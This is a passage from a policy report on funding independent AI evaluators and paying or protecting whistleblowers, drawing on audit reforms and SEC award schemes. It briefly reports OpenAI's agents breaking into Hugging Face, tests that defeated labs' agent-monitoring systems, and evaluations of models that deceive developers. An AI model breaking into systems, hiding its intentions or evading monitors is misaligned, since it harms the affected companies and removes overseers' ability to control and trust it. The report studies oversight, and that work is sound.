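Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particle limit, while back-checks found that 59% did. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit.

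Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported 18 percentage points fewer readings within the limit at plants in the reformed system. The result therefore does not come from better auditors joining the scheme. The evidence is weaker when this comparison also uses the back-checks. The understatement is still 0.15 standard deviations smaller in the reformed system, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time.

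Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations just as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but anything else that changed at the same time could also explain the rise. Higher pay alone probably would not have worked. By their estimate, taking real measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing them, and the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than the old one. An auditor who still invented numbers would have earned more than one who took real measurements, at least until a back-check caught them.

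Plants in the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system, mostly because they released cleaner water. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

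Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator was much harsher with them. It threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases below one and a half times the limit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, though their estimate of what plants spent on cleaning up is incomplete. They also warn that the effects might fade if auditors and back-checkers began to collude.

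### What carries over to AI

Paying evaluators from a central fund is the easiest measure to apply to AI, because it only requires someone other than the developer to hold the money. Back-checks may work better for AI than for factory emissions, which change from day to day, because a second evaluator can test an identical copy of a model if the developer keeps the exact version. The checker still has to allow for chance. If an attack works 10% of the time, two honest evaluators who each try it 100 times could easily report 7% and 13%.

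The accuracy bonus is harder to copy. It works for measurable quantities, such as how often an attack succeeds, but there may be no reliable way to recheck whether a model hides its intentions. An evaluator paid for agreeing with the checker also has a reason to use the checker's methods, even after finding better ones.

The pool could instead plant faults in some models, as a bounty sponsor can, and pay evaluators for finding them. Suppose a thorough evaluator finds each planted fault 80% of the time and a hasty one finds it 20% of the time. If the pool plants five faults and pays a bonus for finding at least three, the thorough evaluator earns it 94% of the time and the hasty one 6% of the time. This would reward care even when the model has no other faults. However, skill at finding planted faults may not carry over to dangers that nobody knows how to plant.

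Random assignment needs a supply of qualified evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, but few organisations can judge whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon or could escape its developer's control. A pool could still choose from a short list of evaluators for each subject. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn the client's business, as an AI evaluator would. But they also cite Max Bazerman and others, who argue that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

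The least certain part is how AI companies would respond. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cleaned up because an accurate report could get their electricity cut off. A developer that faces no penalty for an unfavorable evaluation has less reason to act on it, though publishing the evaluation may embarrass the company into acting.

### How three evaluators are funded

METR is funded mainly by donations. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative run by TED), several foundations, and the UK's AI Security Institute. It also earns a small amount from the European AI Office for technical advice. It has not accepted money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. According to METR's *Updates*, donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

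METR says in *Featured Research* that it takes no payment for assessing the risks of AI systems, but it accepts free access to models and tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for use. A developer annoyed by a report could therefore withdraw free tokens that METR also uses for its other research. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, acknowledged in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, that the organisation was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", citing free access as an example. METR's present ban is stricter than its policy at that time, which allowed donations from some developers' employees, provided that they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funds.

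Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, generally asks for a fair market price and won't accept work if the payment depends on the outcome, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). That rule excludes a bounty for finding deception and a bonus for a clean report. Apollo also refuses unrelated grants and investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer out of evaluations of that developer.

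These rules do not stop a developer from taking its next contract elsewhere. Apollo has since taken on a second commercial interest. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. It had raised money from investors to build tools for monitoring AI agents, and planned to sell them first to companies that lead in developing or using such agents. It may also evaluate some of those companies, and its published rules on conflicts mention grants and investments but not product sales. To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first. Philanthropists still pay for part of its research and governance work.

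Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI argues that outside evaluations often have legitimacy because the evaluators have no conflict of interest, including in choosing which risks to test for. It does not think the science is good enough yet for evaluations to certify that a system is safe. Like METR, it can test a model before release only if the developer provides access.

Other evaluators protect their independence through contract terms. FAR.AI, a research group that also does paid consulting for developers, promises in *We are committed to transparency* to disclose what share of its revenue comes from that work. It keeps the right to publish and says it has turned down contracts that restricted that right. It may withhold a result whose publication would cause harm, such as an unrepaired flaw, but not one that would only help a developer's competitors. SecureBio,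 which assesses biological risks, lets developers read its reports before publication and mark confidential business information for removal. This is reasonable, but the evaluator needs to decide what counts as confidential, because otherwise a developer could remove anything it found embarrassing.

### New demand in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a company with much the same access as its employees. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed them in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment. Apollo Research argues for them in *Our blog*, using the example of OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Apollo argues that testing only a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

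Smaller examples already exist. In work published in March, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. In October METR published a similar test of OpenAI's monitoring, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both tests found new weaknesses.

A developer that voluntarily admits evaluators chooses which ones, unless it gives that choice to someone else. The choice affects who pays. METR takes no payment for risk assessments, so its donors would probably pay for a METR team, while Apollo would normally charge the developer. A developer has more influence over an embedded evaluator that it pays and can ask to leave than over one it pays for a single test, because the embedded evaluator could lose a long relationship. A fixed term that the developer could not end early would reduce this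 influence.

Model access can be a form of payment. In November 2026 OpenAI granted restricted model access to Hacktron, a security firm. Security firms can profit from a model their competitors can't use, so evaluators ought to disclose such access as they would a fee.

Governments are also creating demand for audits. Illinois requires companies to buy annual audits, which were previously optional, and California's auditor registry should help them find auditors. Gujarat had both an annual requirement and approved auditors before the experiment. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and limited each team to 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for a false report. Auditors still misreported on a large scale, because the plants chose and paid them and hardly anyone checked their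 work. If developers in Illinois choose and pay their own auditors, the requirement could produce many uninformative reports. A registry would help more if it also recorded the results of back-checks.

A third source of demand is the voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September. It calls for an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is not legally enforceable, so a company could replace an auditor it found too critical or stop using one.

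### Fees, levies, taxes and donations

Evaluations can be funded in four main ways, and a mixture is possible.

| Source of money | Who bears the cost | Independence | Models likely to be tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per evaluation | The developer | Weak if the developer chooses the evaluator | Those whose developers want a test or must buy one |
| Pooled levy | All developers covered | Strong if the pool assigns evaluators | All those covered, even if the developer is unwilling |
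| Public funding | Taxpayers | Strong against developers, weaker against ministers | Those the government considers important |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Strong if the evaluator doesn't rely on developers for free access | Those that interest donors and that developers open to testing |

Charging developers a fee makes them pay for the risk they create, and a company that buys many tests has a reason to look for good value. But it may also prefer evaluators who give it favourable reports. A government could keep the fee but let an independent body choose the evaluator and set the price, which would reproduce the main features of the Gujarat reform without a permanent fund.

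A pooled levy need not be expensive. Suppose six developers together release 20 important models a year, each evaluation costs $500,000, and the pool pays to repeat one evaluation in five. The total is $12 million a year, an average of $2 million per developer. Embedded teams would cost more because they work all year. Charging for each model tested would give developers a reason to argue that a new model was only a small update, so it would be safer to base the levy on revenue or spending on computing.

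Public funding can cover risks that no company wants to pay to examine, and government staff may be able to use classified information. But a government that wants its own AI industry to grow may not welcome bad news about it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, separates designing a test from running it. Government staff could design tests, alone or with contractors, and so could grant-funded outside groups or the companies themselves. A public body could therefore write the tests for biological weapons risks and have an independent organisation run them. The paper also recommends accrediting evaluators and helping match them with developers.

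Donations let an evaluator work on questions no client will pay for, but a few donors may supply most of the money. Epoch AI's *Support us* shows that Epoch, an institute that studies AI progress, received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. The same foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, gave Apollo about $2.2 million, according to its *Apollo Research General Support*. If a funder of that size changed its priorities, several organisations could lose income at once.

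METR's $71 million in commitments would pay for almost six years of the hypothetical levy, so money is probably not the main obstacle to testing the most important models. But neither a donor nor a voluntary pool can make a developer give evaluators access to its systems. If members can leave a pool after a bad report, the pool also has a reason to keep them happy, just as an evaluator that depends on its clients' fees does.

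## Do cash awards bring out whistleblowers?

A developer can refuse to let outside evaluators in, but some of its employees already know what the evaluators would have looked for. An engineer may know, for example, that a model failed a safety test and that her managers reported a pass. Governments have long paid insiders for such information, mostly to uncover fraud. The two main schemes are American, and both pay informants a share of the money the government recovers.

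### How the main schemes pay

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rewards people whose original information leads to an enforcement action with sanctions above $1 million. The law requires it to pay them a total of 10% to 30% of the money it collects. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a whistleblower can normally expect the full 30% if that comes to no more than $5 million, which is the case when the SEC collects up to about $16.7 million. The SEC can reduce the award if the whistleblower reported late, took part in the wrongdoing or obstructed their employer's compliance system. In fiscal 2025 it reduced eight awards for delay and four for involvement in the misconduct.

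The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company on the government's behalf for defrauding the government. A typical case concerns false bills to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. The lawsuit stays secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take it over. If the department declines, the whistleblower can continue alone. Whistleblowers typically receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B*. They filed a record 1,297 suits in fiscal 2025, up from 980 the year before. The department reported more than $5.3 billion in settlements and judgments from these and earlier suits.

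That total overstates the money received because it includes judgments still on appeal, among them a $1.6 billion verdict against a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, according to the Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*. This helps explain why whistleblowers' awards, which Mondaq's *Department of Justice Announces Record Breaking Year for False Claim Act Cases* puts at a little over $330 million, were only about 6% of the total.

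The table gives the SEC's figures for its last three fiscal years, which end on 30 September. The 2026 figures come from Smoak (2026), *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, and Legal 500 (2026), *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review*.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tips received | 24,980 | About 27,000 | About 26,000 |
| People given awards | 47 | 48 | 65 |
| Total awarded | $255 million | $60 million | $158 million |
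| Average award | $5.4 million | $1.3 million | $2.4 million |
| Sanctions ordered, all cases | $8.2 billion | $17.9 billion | $1.1 billion |

The SEC can't pay an award until the case ends, so most awards in a given year are for tips from earlier years. The collapse in sanctions in 2026 will therefore probably reduce awards in later years. If tips led to a fifth of that year's $1.1 billion in sanctions, the SEC could pay at most about $66 million for them.

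The SEC also denied awards to 275 people in fiscal 2025. Some had never given their information to the enforcement staff, or the staff had not used it. Others had only repeated what they learned elsewhere, or had come forward after investigators contacted them. Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* describes a man who told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme but approached the SEC only when its investigation was well under way. An appeals court upheld the SEC's decision to deny him an award.

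The share of whistleblower award claims that the SEC denies varies a lot from year to year. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a law firm, put denials at about 58% of decisions in 2022 and 75% in 2023. The advocacy outlet Whistleblower Network News reported that the SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 (*SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*), although the year ended with more awards than the one before. People file these claims for money after the SEC has won a case, so denial rates are weak evidence about the quality of the original tips.

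### Evidence that awards work

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traces how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors or the SEC did. The SEC's present award scheme did not yet exist, but health-care workers could often seek awards under the False Claims Act because the government pays for so much medical treatment. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. If awards caused the whole difference, employees would not have exposed about two-thirds of those health-care frauds without them. That probably overstates the effect of awards, because a billing clerk can spot a false bill more easily than most employees can spot a false balance sheet.

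*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, compares parts of the United States rather than industries. Appeals courts have interpreted the False Claims Act differently, so whistleblowers could expect more money in some places than in others. More people sued where the expected award was larger. The Justice Department also investigated their cases for longer, and joined and settled a larger share of them. Those shares should have fallen if larger awards had mainly attracted weak claims.

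More lawsuits are useful only if they reduce fraud. Jetson Leder-Luis's *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* compares Medicare spending on the treatments named in several large whistleblower cases with spending on treatments the cases did not affect. Settlements of about $1.9 billion were followed by savings of roughly $19 billion over five years. The study covers large, successful cases, so an average lawsuit must save much less. Still, the result suggests counting only the money recovered can miss most of the benefit.

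The size and certainty of the award both seem to matter. From 1989 the SEC ran a scheme that covered only insider trading, limited awards to 10% of the penalty and left payment to the SEC's discretion. The SEC's inspector general found in 2010 that the scheme had paid a total of $159,537 to five people in about twenty years. In every recent year, the scheme that replaced it has paid the average recipient more than that total. Congress changed the scope, the percentage and the guarantee of payment at the same time, so nobody can tell which change mattered most.

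### Britain's objections

Britain's two main financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, advised Parliament against awards in a July 2014 note, *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*. They said there was no empirical evidence that awards raised the number or quality of disclosures. They also argued that awards benefit only the few people whose information leads to a fine, are costly to administer, and could tempt people to report maliciously or entrap others.

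Theo Nyreröd and Giancarlo Spagnolo replied in *Myths and numbers on whistleblower rewards* (2021) that much of the case against awards had no empirical support or contradicted independent research. The regulators' claim about evidence was already hard to defend in 2014, four years after Dyck and colleagues published. The regulators are right that few whistleblowers win awards, as the SEC's figures show, but that is a reason to protect whistleblowers from retaliation as well as paying some of them. The fear of malicious reports has some basis, though American schemes discourage them by requiring sworn statements and paying nothing for accusations that fail.

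British policy has since moved towards awards, though not at the two financial regulators. In 2023 the competition authority raised its maximum reward for information about cartels from £100,000 to £250,000. In November 2025 the tax authority introduced a scheme close to the SEC's in design. Awards are 15% to 30% of the extra tax a tip brings in, provided that the authority collects at least £1.5 million.

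### The cost of hearing from everyone

Anyone in the world can send the SEC a tip. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 it received in 2025, after sending more than 14,000 the year before. If sorting a tip takes half an hour, the 2025 tips would take 13,500 hours, or the work of seven or eight full-time staff. More than three of those staff would be sorting tips from the same two people. The actual workload is probably lower because reviewers will recognise the senders.

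The SEC can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five people in 2025. This power does not cover someone who sends thousands of tips but never applies for an award.

A whistleblower program reviews tips and later decides who deserves an award, while a bug bounty usually does both at once. In fiscal 2024 the SEC's whistleblower office had 18 attorneys, plus supervisors and support staff, and received 396 award applications. If the attorneys had done nothing else, they could have spent about 80 hours on each application. Whistleblowers' lawyers told Jarvis (2026, *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*) that AI was causing a surge of tips, some of which might lead to strong cases. The SEC's total number of tips fell slightly in 2026, but a drop in tips from the two repeat senders could be hiding a surge.

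Under the False Claims Act, private lawyers do some of the screening. A lawyer who is paid a share of the award only if the case succeeds has good reason to refuse weak cases before the government sees them. The government's own screening then misses some cases that bring in money. The National Law Review's *DOJ Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries in FY 2025* (2026) reports $2.3 billion from cases the Justice Department declined to join and $3.0 billion from those it joined, though much of the $2.3 billion is the Johnson & Johnson verdict now on appeal.

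Lawyers' fees and delays make an award worth much less to a whistleblower than its face value. Suppose that a report has a 10% chance of leading to a $10 million sanction, which the SEC collects in full. At the maximum rate of 30%, the award would be $3 million, and a lawyer working for a third of it would leave her $2 million. If the money takes six years to arrive and she discounts the future at 10% a year, it is worth about $1.1 million today. With a 10% chance of receiving it, her expected gain is about $113,000. If reporting also carries a one-in-four chance of losing $1 million in unvested shares, her expected loss is $250,000, so the award is too small to make up for the risk. A $100 million sanction would be enough even at the minimum rate of 10%, because her expected gain would be about $376,000.

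Whistleblowers can wait for their money even after the SEC grants an award. The SEC paid out $170 million in fiscal 2025, nearly three times what it awarded that year, because it was still paying earlier awards. One whistleblower identified key witnesses and documents and saved investigators a lot of time, but received nothing when the SEC granted the award because the agency had not collected any of the sanctions.

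### Paying only for results

Anyone can submit a tip to a scheme like this, but very few people are paid. Leaving out the two repeat senders, the SEC received about 15,000 tips in 2025 and rewarded 48 people, or roughly one for every 300 tips. The $1 million threshold limits awards to large cases, and because the SEC pays only on results, it does not pay for persuasive tips that turn out to be false. An open bug bounty for AI safety cannot easily screen reports this way, because it has to decide whether a reported behaviour matters before any court or regulator has ruled on it.

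Paying only for results has two weaknesses. First, a whistleblower who reports honestly and is right may still earn nothing because the agency lacked staff, settled for less than $1 million or could not collect the fine. Second, the award grows with the offence, so an insider could gain by waiting for the fraud to grow. A whistleblower earns nothing from a $900,000 sanction but up to $330,000 from a $1.1 million sanction, and each further $1 million could add $300,000. The SEC can reduce awards for delay, which weakens the incentive to wait, but only when it can tell how long the whistleblower knew.

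### Tips about smuggled chips

The most developed award proposal connected with AI concerns hardware. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the rules, has little information about where chips go. For example, according to Lawfare, chips made by the Taiwanese company TSMC reached the sanctioned Chinese company Huawei, and the violation was discovered only when TechInsights, a research firm, examined a Huawei product. By then millions of chips had been shipped.

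The US Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would pay tipsters 10% to 30% of the fines that BIS collects. Senators Mike Rounds (Republican) and Mark Warner (Democrat) introduced it in April 2025, and the Senate passed it on 20 May 2026. Foreigners could claim awards, which matters because most violations happen abroad. BIS would have to judge each report's credibility within 60 days and investigate every credible one. People could report anonymously but might have to identify themselves to be paid, and they would have to swear under penalty of perjury that their information is true.

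The bill differs from the SEC scheme in ways that affect its cost. The *Issue Brief* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes a $1 million threshold, but the text that the Senate passed has none. A small tip could therefore earn a small award, and BIS would have more claims to assess. The bill also lets BIS bar someone from reporting after several reports that were not credible, which would cover the SEC's two prolific senders. This power matters more because the 60-day deadline would prevent BIS from leaving large numbers of tips unread.

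Payment is also less certain. The SEC must pay a qualifying whistleblower, whereas under the Senate text the Commerce Secretary "may pay". That discretion resembles the SEC's old insider-trading scheme, which hardly anyone used successfully. Smaller changes, such as making awards mandatory above a modest threshold, would give insiders a firmer promise of payment and spare BIS from handling the least valuable claims.

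Possible awards vary widely. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of a transaction. IAPS calculates that a $1 billion fine on TSMC, which it considered possible, could have produced a $300 million award. But there might have been no award in that case, because the bill rewards individuals who give the government information it does not already have, and TechInsights told TSMC, which then told the government. Since 2011, BIS has collected only $29 million in penalties in the median year. If tips had led to all of those penalties, that year's awards would have totaled between $2.9 million and $8.7 million.

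Fines are also hardest to collect from some of the most likely smugglers. IAPS notes that many are small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, with no American assets and too little money to pay a suitable fine. Their employees would have little reason to expect an award. Some insiders evidently report anyway. In March 2025, after an anonymous tip, Singapore arrested three people in a case involving $390 million worth of AI servers. IAPS takes the case as a sign that insiders are willing to come forward, but it also shows that BIS might receive some reports without paying for them.

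IAPS also worried that BIS might pursue fines to raise revenue if it could spend the proceeds freely, and recommended limiting the money to awards and running the scheme. The Senate text still lets BIS spend what is left on general enforcement after paying outstanding awards. Any money remaining at the end of the year goes to the Treasury.

The House version came out of committee on 22 April 2026, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. In November The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) named three chip bills in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, but not the Stop Stealing our Chips Act. The Act will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

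### Why AI laboratories are harder

Chip smuggling is illegal and carries heavy fines, which can fund an award scheme. Most of the dangers that an AI developer's employee might report don't carry such fines. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), from a group that supports AI whistleblowers, points out that nobody can report a violation of the law if no law covers the conduct. If a developer finds that its model can help someone make a pathogen and releases it anyway, there may be no fine, and an award set at 30% of the fine would then be zero.

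Some existing whistleblower award schemes could apply to some AI safety problems. A developer that tells investors its model passed a safety test it failed may have committed securities fraud, and one that makes the same claim to win a government contract may have violated the False Claims Act. An insider who reported either could seek an award. But the size of the award would depend on what investors or the government lost, not on the danger to the public, so reporting a false claim about a minor product could earn more than warning about a catastrophically dangerous one.

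Penalties under newer American AI laws are small. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, caps them at $1 million per violation. That maximum falls just short of the SEC's threshold for awards, and a 30% award from it would be $300,000 before the lawyer's share. The European Union can fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide revenue, so a developer with $10 billion in revenue could owe $300 million. Awards of 10% to 30% of that fine would be $30 million to $90 million, but the EU's AI law does not offer awards.

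The leading American proposal for laboratory staff, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect whistleblowers without paying them. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* supports the bill, which covers employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger to the public even if it breaks no law. That wider definition suits protection but is hard to use for awards. An agency can decide that an employee's worry was reasonable without putting a value on it, but to pay an award it would have to set an amount. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, add that the bill may leave out evaluators whom developers hire to test their models.

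An award scheme copied from finance could also exclude the best-informed people. The chip bill generally denies awards to compliance and internal audit staff, so that they don't seek awards for information they are already paid to report internally. They can still claim an award if they told their superiors at least 120 days earlier, or in certain urgent cases. At an AI developer, the equivalent staff would be the safety and evaluation teams. A 120-day wait is tolerable for an accounting fraud, but a developer could train and release a new model in that time.

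### Prizes without fines

A government could pay fixed sums from its budget instead of a share of fines. The State Department's Rewards for Justice programme has done this since 1984 for information on terrorism and other threats, and says it has paid more than $250 million to over 125 people. For AI, an agency could publish a short list of concealed facts it would pay for, such as a test result showing that a model gives real help with biological weapons. It would need experts to judge each report, since no court would have confirmed its claims. A levy on developers, like the one that could fund evaluators, could cover the cost.

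A charity could offer similar prizes more quickly, but at greater legal risk. Employees of AI developers usually have a duty to keep their employer's secrets, and American trade-secret law treats inducing someone to break such a duty as an improper way to obtain a secret. A charity that advertised $1 million for internal safety documents could be sued, and so could an employee who supplied them. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. It does not cover disclosures to a charity, and it may not cover reports of dangers that break no law, even to an official.

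The charity could reduce this risk by never receiving the information. It could pay people who had already reported to a government body through a lawful channel, and judge them only on what later became public. A prize that nobody expects is safer still because it cannot have induced anyone to report, but for the same reason the first such prize brings in no additional reports. A standing prize gives a clearer incentive but looks more like an inducement. It also has to be large enough to cover an insider's losses and to avoid displacing the sense of duty that already moves some people to report.

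Covering whistleblowers' losses may be a better use of donated money than offering a prize. The insider above, whose expected loss is $250,000, would need a prize of $2.5 million if she had a 10% chance of winning it. A fund could instead promise to replace her shares if she lost them. Either would cost $250,000 on average, but most people would much prefer the fund, because it would pay them if they lost something, while a prize depends on a panel's decision. The fund's payment also wouldn't depend on what she disclosed, so it looks less like buying secrets, although a charity would still need legal advice before promising it to current employees.

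## What makes employees report safety problems inside their company?

A fund that replaces lost shares helps employees who take a warning outside the company. But most concerns start inside the company, and the quickest way to deal with an unsafe model is usually to tell someone who can delay its release.

Employees differ from outside testers in what they already earn and what they can lose. An engineer on a safety team is paid to find problems, so rewarding each report would mostly pay for reports the company would get anyway. She also helps build the model, its filters and its tests. She could leave in a flaw for a friend to report, or hold back a finding until the company announces a bonus.

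In the terms used earlier for outside testers, an employee's search cost, *e*, is close to zero, but her expected loss from reporting, *d*, can be large. Suppose a report has a 10% chance of losing her a promotion or her job, and that either would cost her $300,000. Her expected loss is $30,000, and a $5,000 bonus covers a sixth of it. A procedure that halved the chance of retaliation would be worth $15,000 to her.

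Retaliation can also take forms that are hard to prove, such as isolation at work. In a review of the research, Tilton (2018), in *Women and Whistleblowing*, writes that employees pay less attention to a company's official encouragement than to what happened to earlier whistleblowers.

### Rewards, fines, duties and protection

*The incentives matrix* (Feldman and Lobel, 2010) compared four legal ways to encourage reporting: protection from retaliation, a duty to report, a fine for staying silent and a cash reward. In a series of experimental surveys, a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees considered cases of misconduct at work and said how they would respond.

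The effect of money depended on how wrong the misconduct seemed. When people thought it was serious, their motivation was mostly moral, and in some cases offering a reward reduced reporting. When they thought it was minor, outside incentives mattered much more. Financial fraud produced a weaker moral reaction than offences such as sexual harassment, which may be one reason the government awards described above work for fraud.

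For an AI developer, this suggests that cash is least useful for the most serious warnings. It might do more to encourage reports of mundane mistakes that nobody feels strongly about, such as running a safety test on the wrong version of a model.

Surveys of this kind record what people say they would do. Feldman and Lobel also found a "holier-than-thou effect", people's tendency to think themselves more principled than others, so participants may have understated how much money would move them. But experiments with real choices also suggest that cash isn't the only thing that works. Schmolke and Utikal (2016) found in *Whistleblowing*, a laboratory study, that people were more likely to report when offered rewards, when insiders were fined for staying silent, and even when simply commanded to report, which costs almost nothing.

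Fiorin (2021) asked 2,040 employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance, and offered a randomly chosen half of them money for reporting an absence. He also varied whether the employees thought a report would have consequences. Among those told about the penalties an absent colleague might face, 15% reported someone without payment and 10% with it. Among those promised that the government would never see their reports, payment raised the share from 6% to 12%.

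Fiorin's explanation is that people find it wrong to be paid for harming a colleague. If so, a developer should distinguish reports about a model from reports about a person. An engineer who reports that a filter misses some dangerous questions need not accuse anyone, so a reward is unlikely to offend her. But if she reports that her manager hid a failed test, a reward could make her look like a paid informer to her colleagues and to herself.

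### Paying for what can be counted

Even for reports about a model, a bonus per report can reduce safety by drawing effort away from other work. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the standard account of this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). They wanted to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to incentives.

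In their model, an employee divides her effort between tasks, and the employer can tie pay only to the tasks it can measure. Suppose there is one measured task and one unmeasured task. The best bonus for each unit of the measured task is

bonus = (*B*₁ − *k* × *B*₂) / (1 + *N*)

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of measured and unmeasured work, respectively, and *k* is how much unmeasured work the employee drops for each extra unit of measured work. *N* is larger when the measure is noisy, the employee dislikes risk or her effort responds little to pay. The employer gains *B*₁ from each extra unit of measured work but loses *k* × *B*₂ of unmeasured work. If the loss is larger, the best bonus is zero or negative, however accurate the measure.

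Suppose an evaluator works 40 hours a week. She writes three hazard reports, which take four hours each, and spends the other 28 hours investigating whether a model hides its intentions. Each report is worth $500 to her employer, and each hour of investigation is worth $150. One more report would displace $600 of investigation, which is more than the report is worth, so the best bonus for reports is zero.

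Her employer nevertheless offers $100 per report, and she starts to write eight a week. That leaves eight hours for the investigation.

| | Before the bonus | After the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard reports per week | 3 | 8 |
| Value of reports | $1,500 | $4,000 |
| Hours of investigation | 28 | 8 |
| Value of investigation | $4,200 | $1,200 |
| Bonuses paid | $0 | $800 |
| Net value to the employer | $5,700 | $4,400 |

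A manager who looked only at the number of reports would think the scheme was a great success. The example also assumes that the extra reports are as good as the first three. If the employee splits one hazard into several reports, the loss is larger.

The result would differ for staff whose main job isn't safety. A salesperson who sees a chatbot give a customer dangerous advice can report it in ten minutes and drops almost no other work, so *k* is close to zero. If a company pays for reports at all, it should therefore pay people outside the safety team.

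Employers can also reduce the distortion by weakening the incentive on the task they can measure. *Incentives for Lawyers* (2017) describes an international law firm that paid team leaders a commission on work billed to clients, which gave them little reason to train junior lawyers or attend firm meetings. The firm cut the commission so that leaders would spend more time on those tasks. At an AI developer, the equivalent of the commission might be a bonus for shipping a product on time.

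### Bonuses for having nothing to report

Many employers have rewarded teams for reporting few injuries instead of paying workers to report problems. In 2012 roughly a fifth of American manufacturers had such schemes. They encourage workers to avoid accidents but also to hide them. If each member of a 20-person crew will get $500 for a month without injuries, a worker who reports a sprained wrist costs the crew $10,000, and everyone knows who reported it. Nobody has measured well how many injuries go unreported for this reason. American regulators have allowed the schemes since 2018 as long as employers take steps to ensure workers still feel free to report injuries.

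Even an accurate low injury count can mislead managers. BP's refinery in Texas City recorded its lowest injury rate ever in 2004, and in March 2005 an explosion there killed 15 people. Injury rates mostly reflect common accidents such as falls, so the refinery's rate was a poor measure of the condition of its equipment.

AI developers may reward silence without meaning to. If a safety report delays a launch and the whole team loses its bonus, the person who wrote the report is in the same position as a worker whose injury report loses the crew its safety bonus. Employees who own shares have a further reason to hope that a model is ready. Before a developer pays anyone to report, it could remove the penalty for reporting, for example by basing the team's bonus on finishing the evaluation instead of releasing the model.

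### Immunity instead of cash

American aviation has collected safety reports for half a century without paying for them. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they were allowed to descend. Six weeks earlier, pilots from another airline had nearly made the same mistake, and that airline had warned only its own crews.

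The Federal Aviation Administration set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. NASA's analysts read each one, remove the names and share what they learn.

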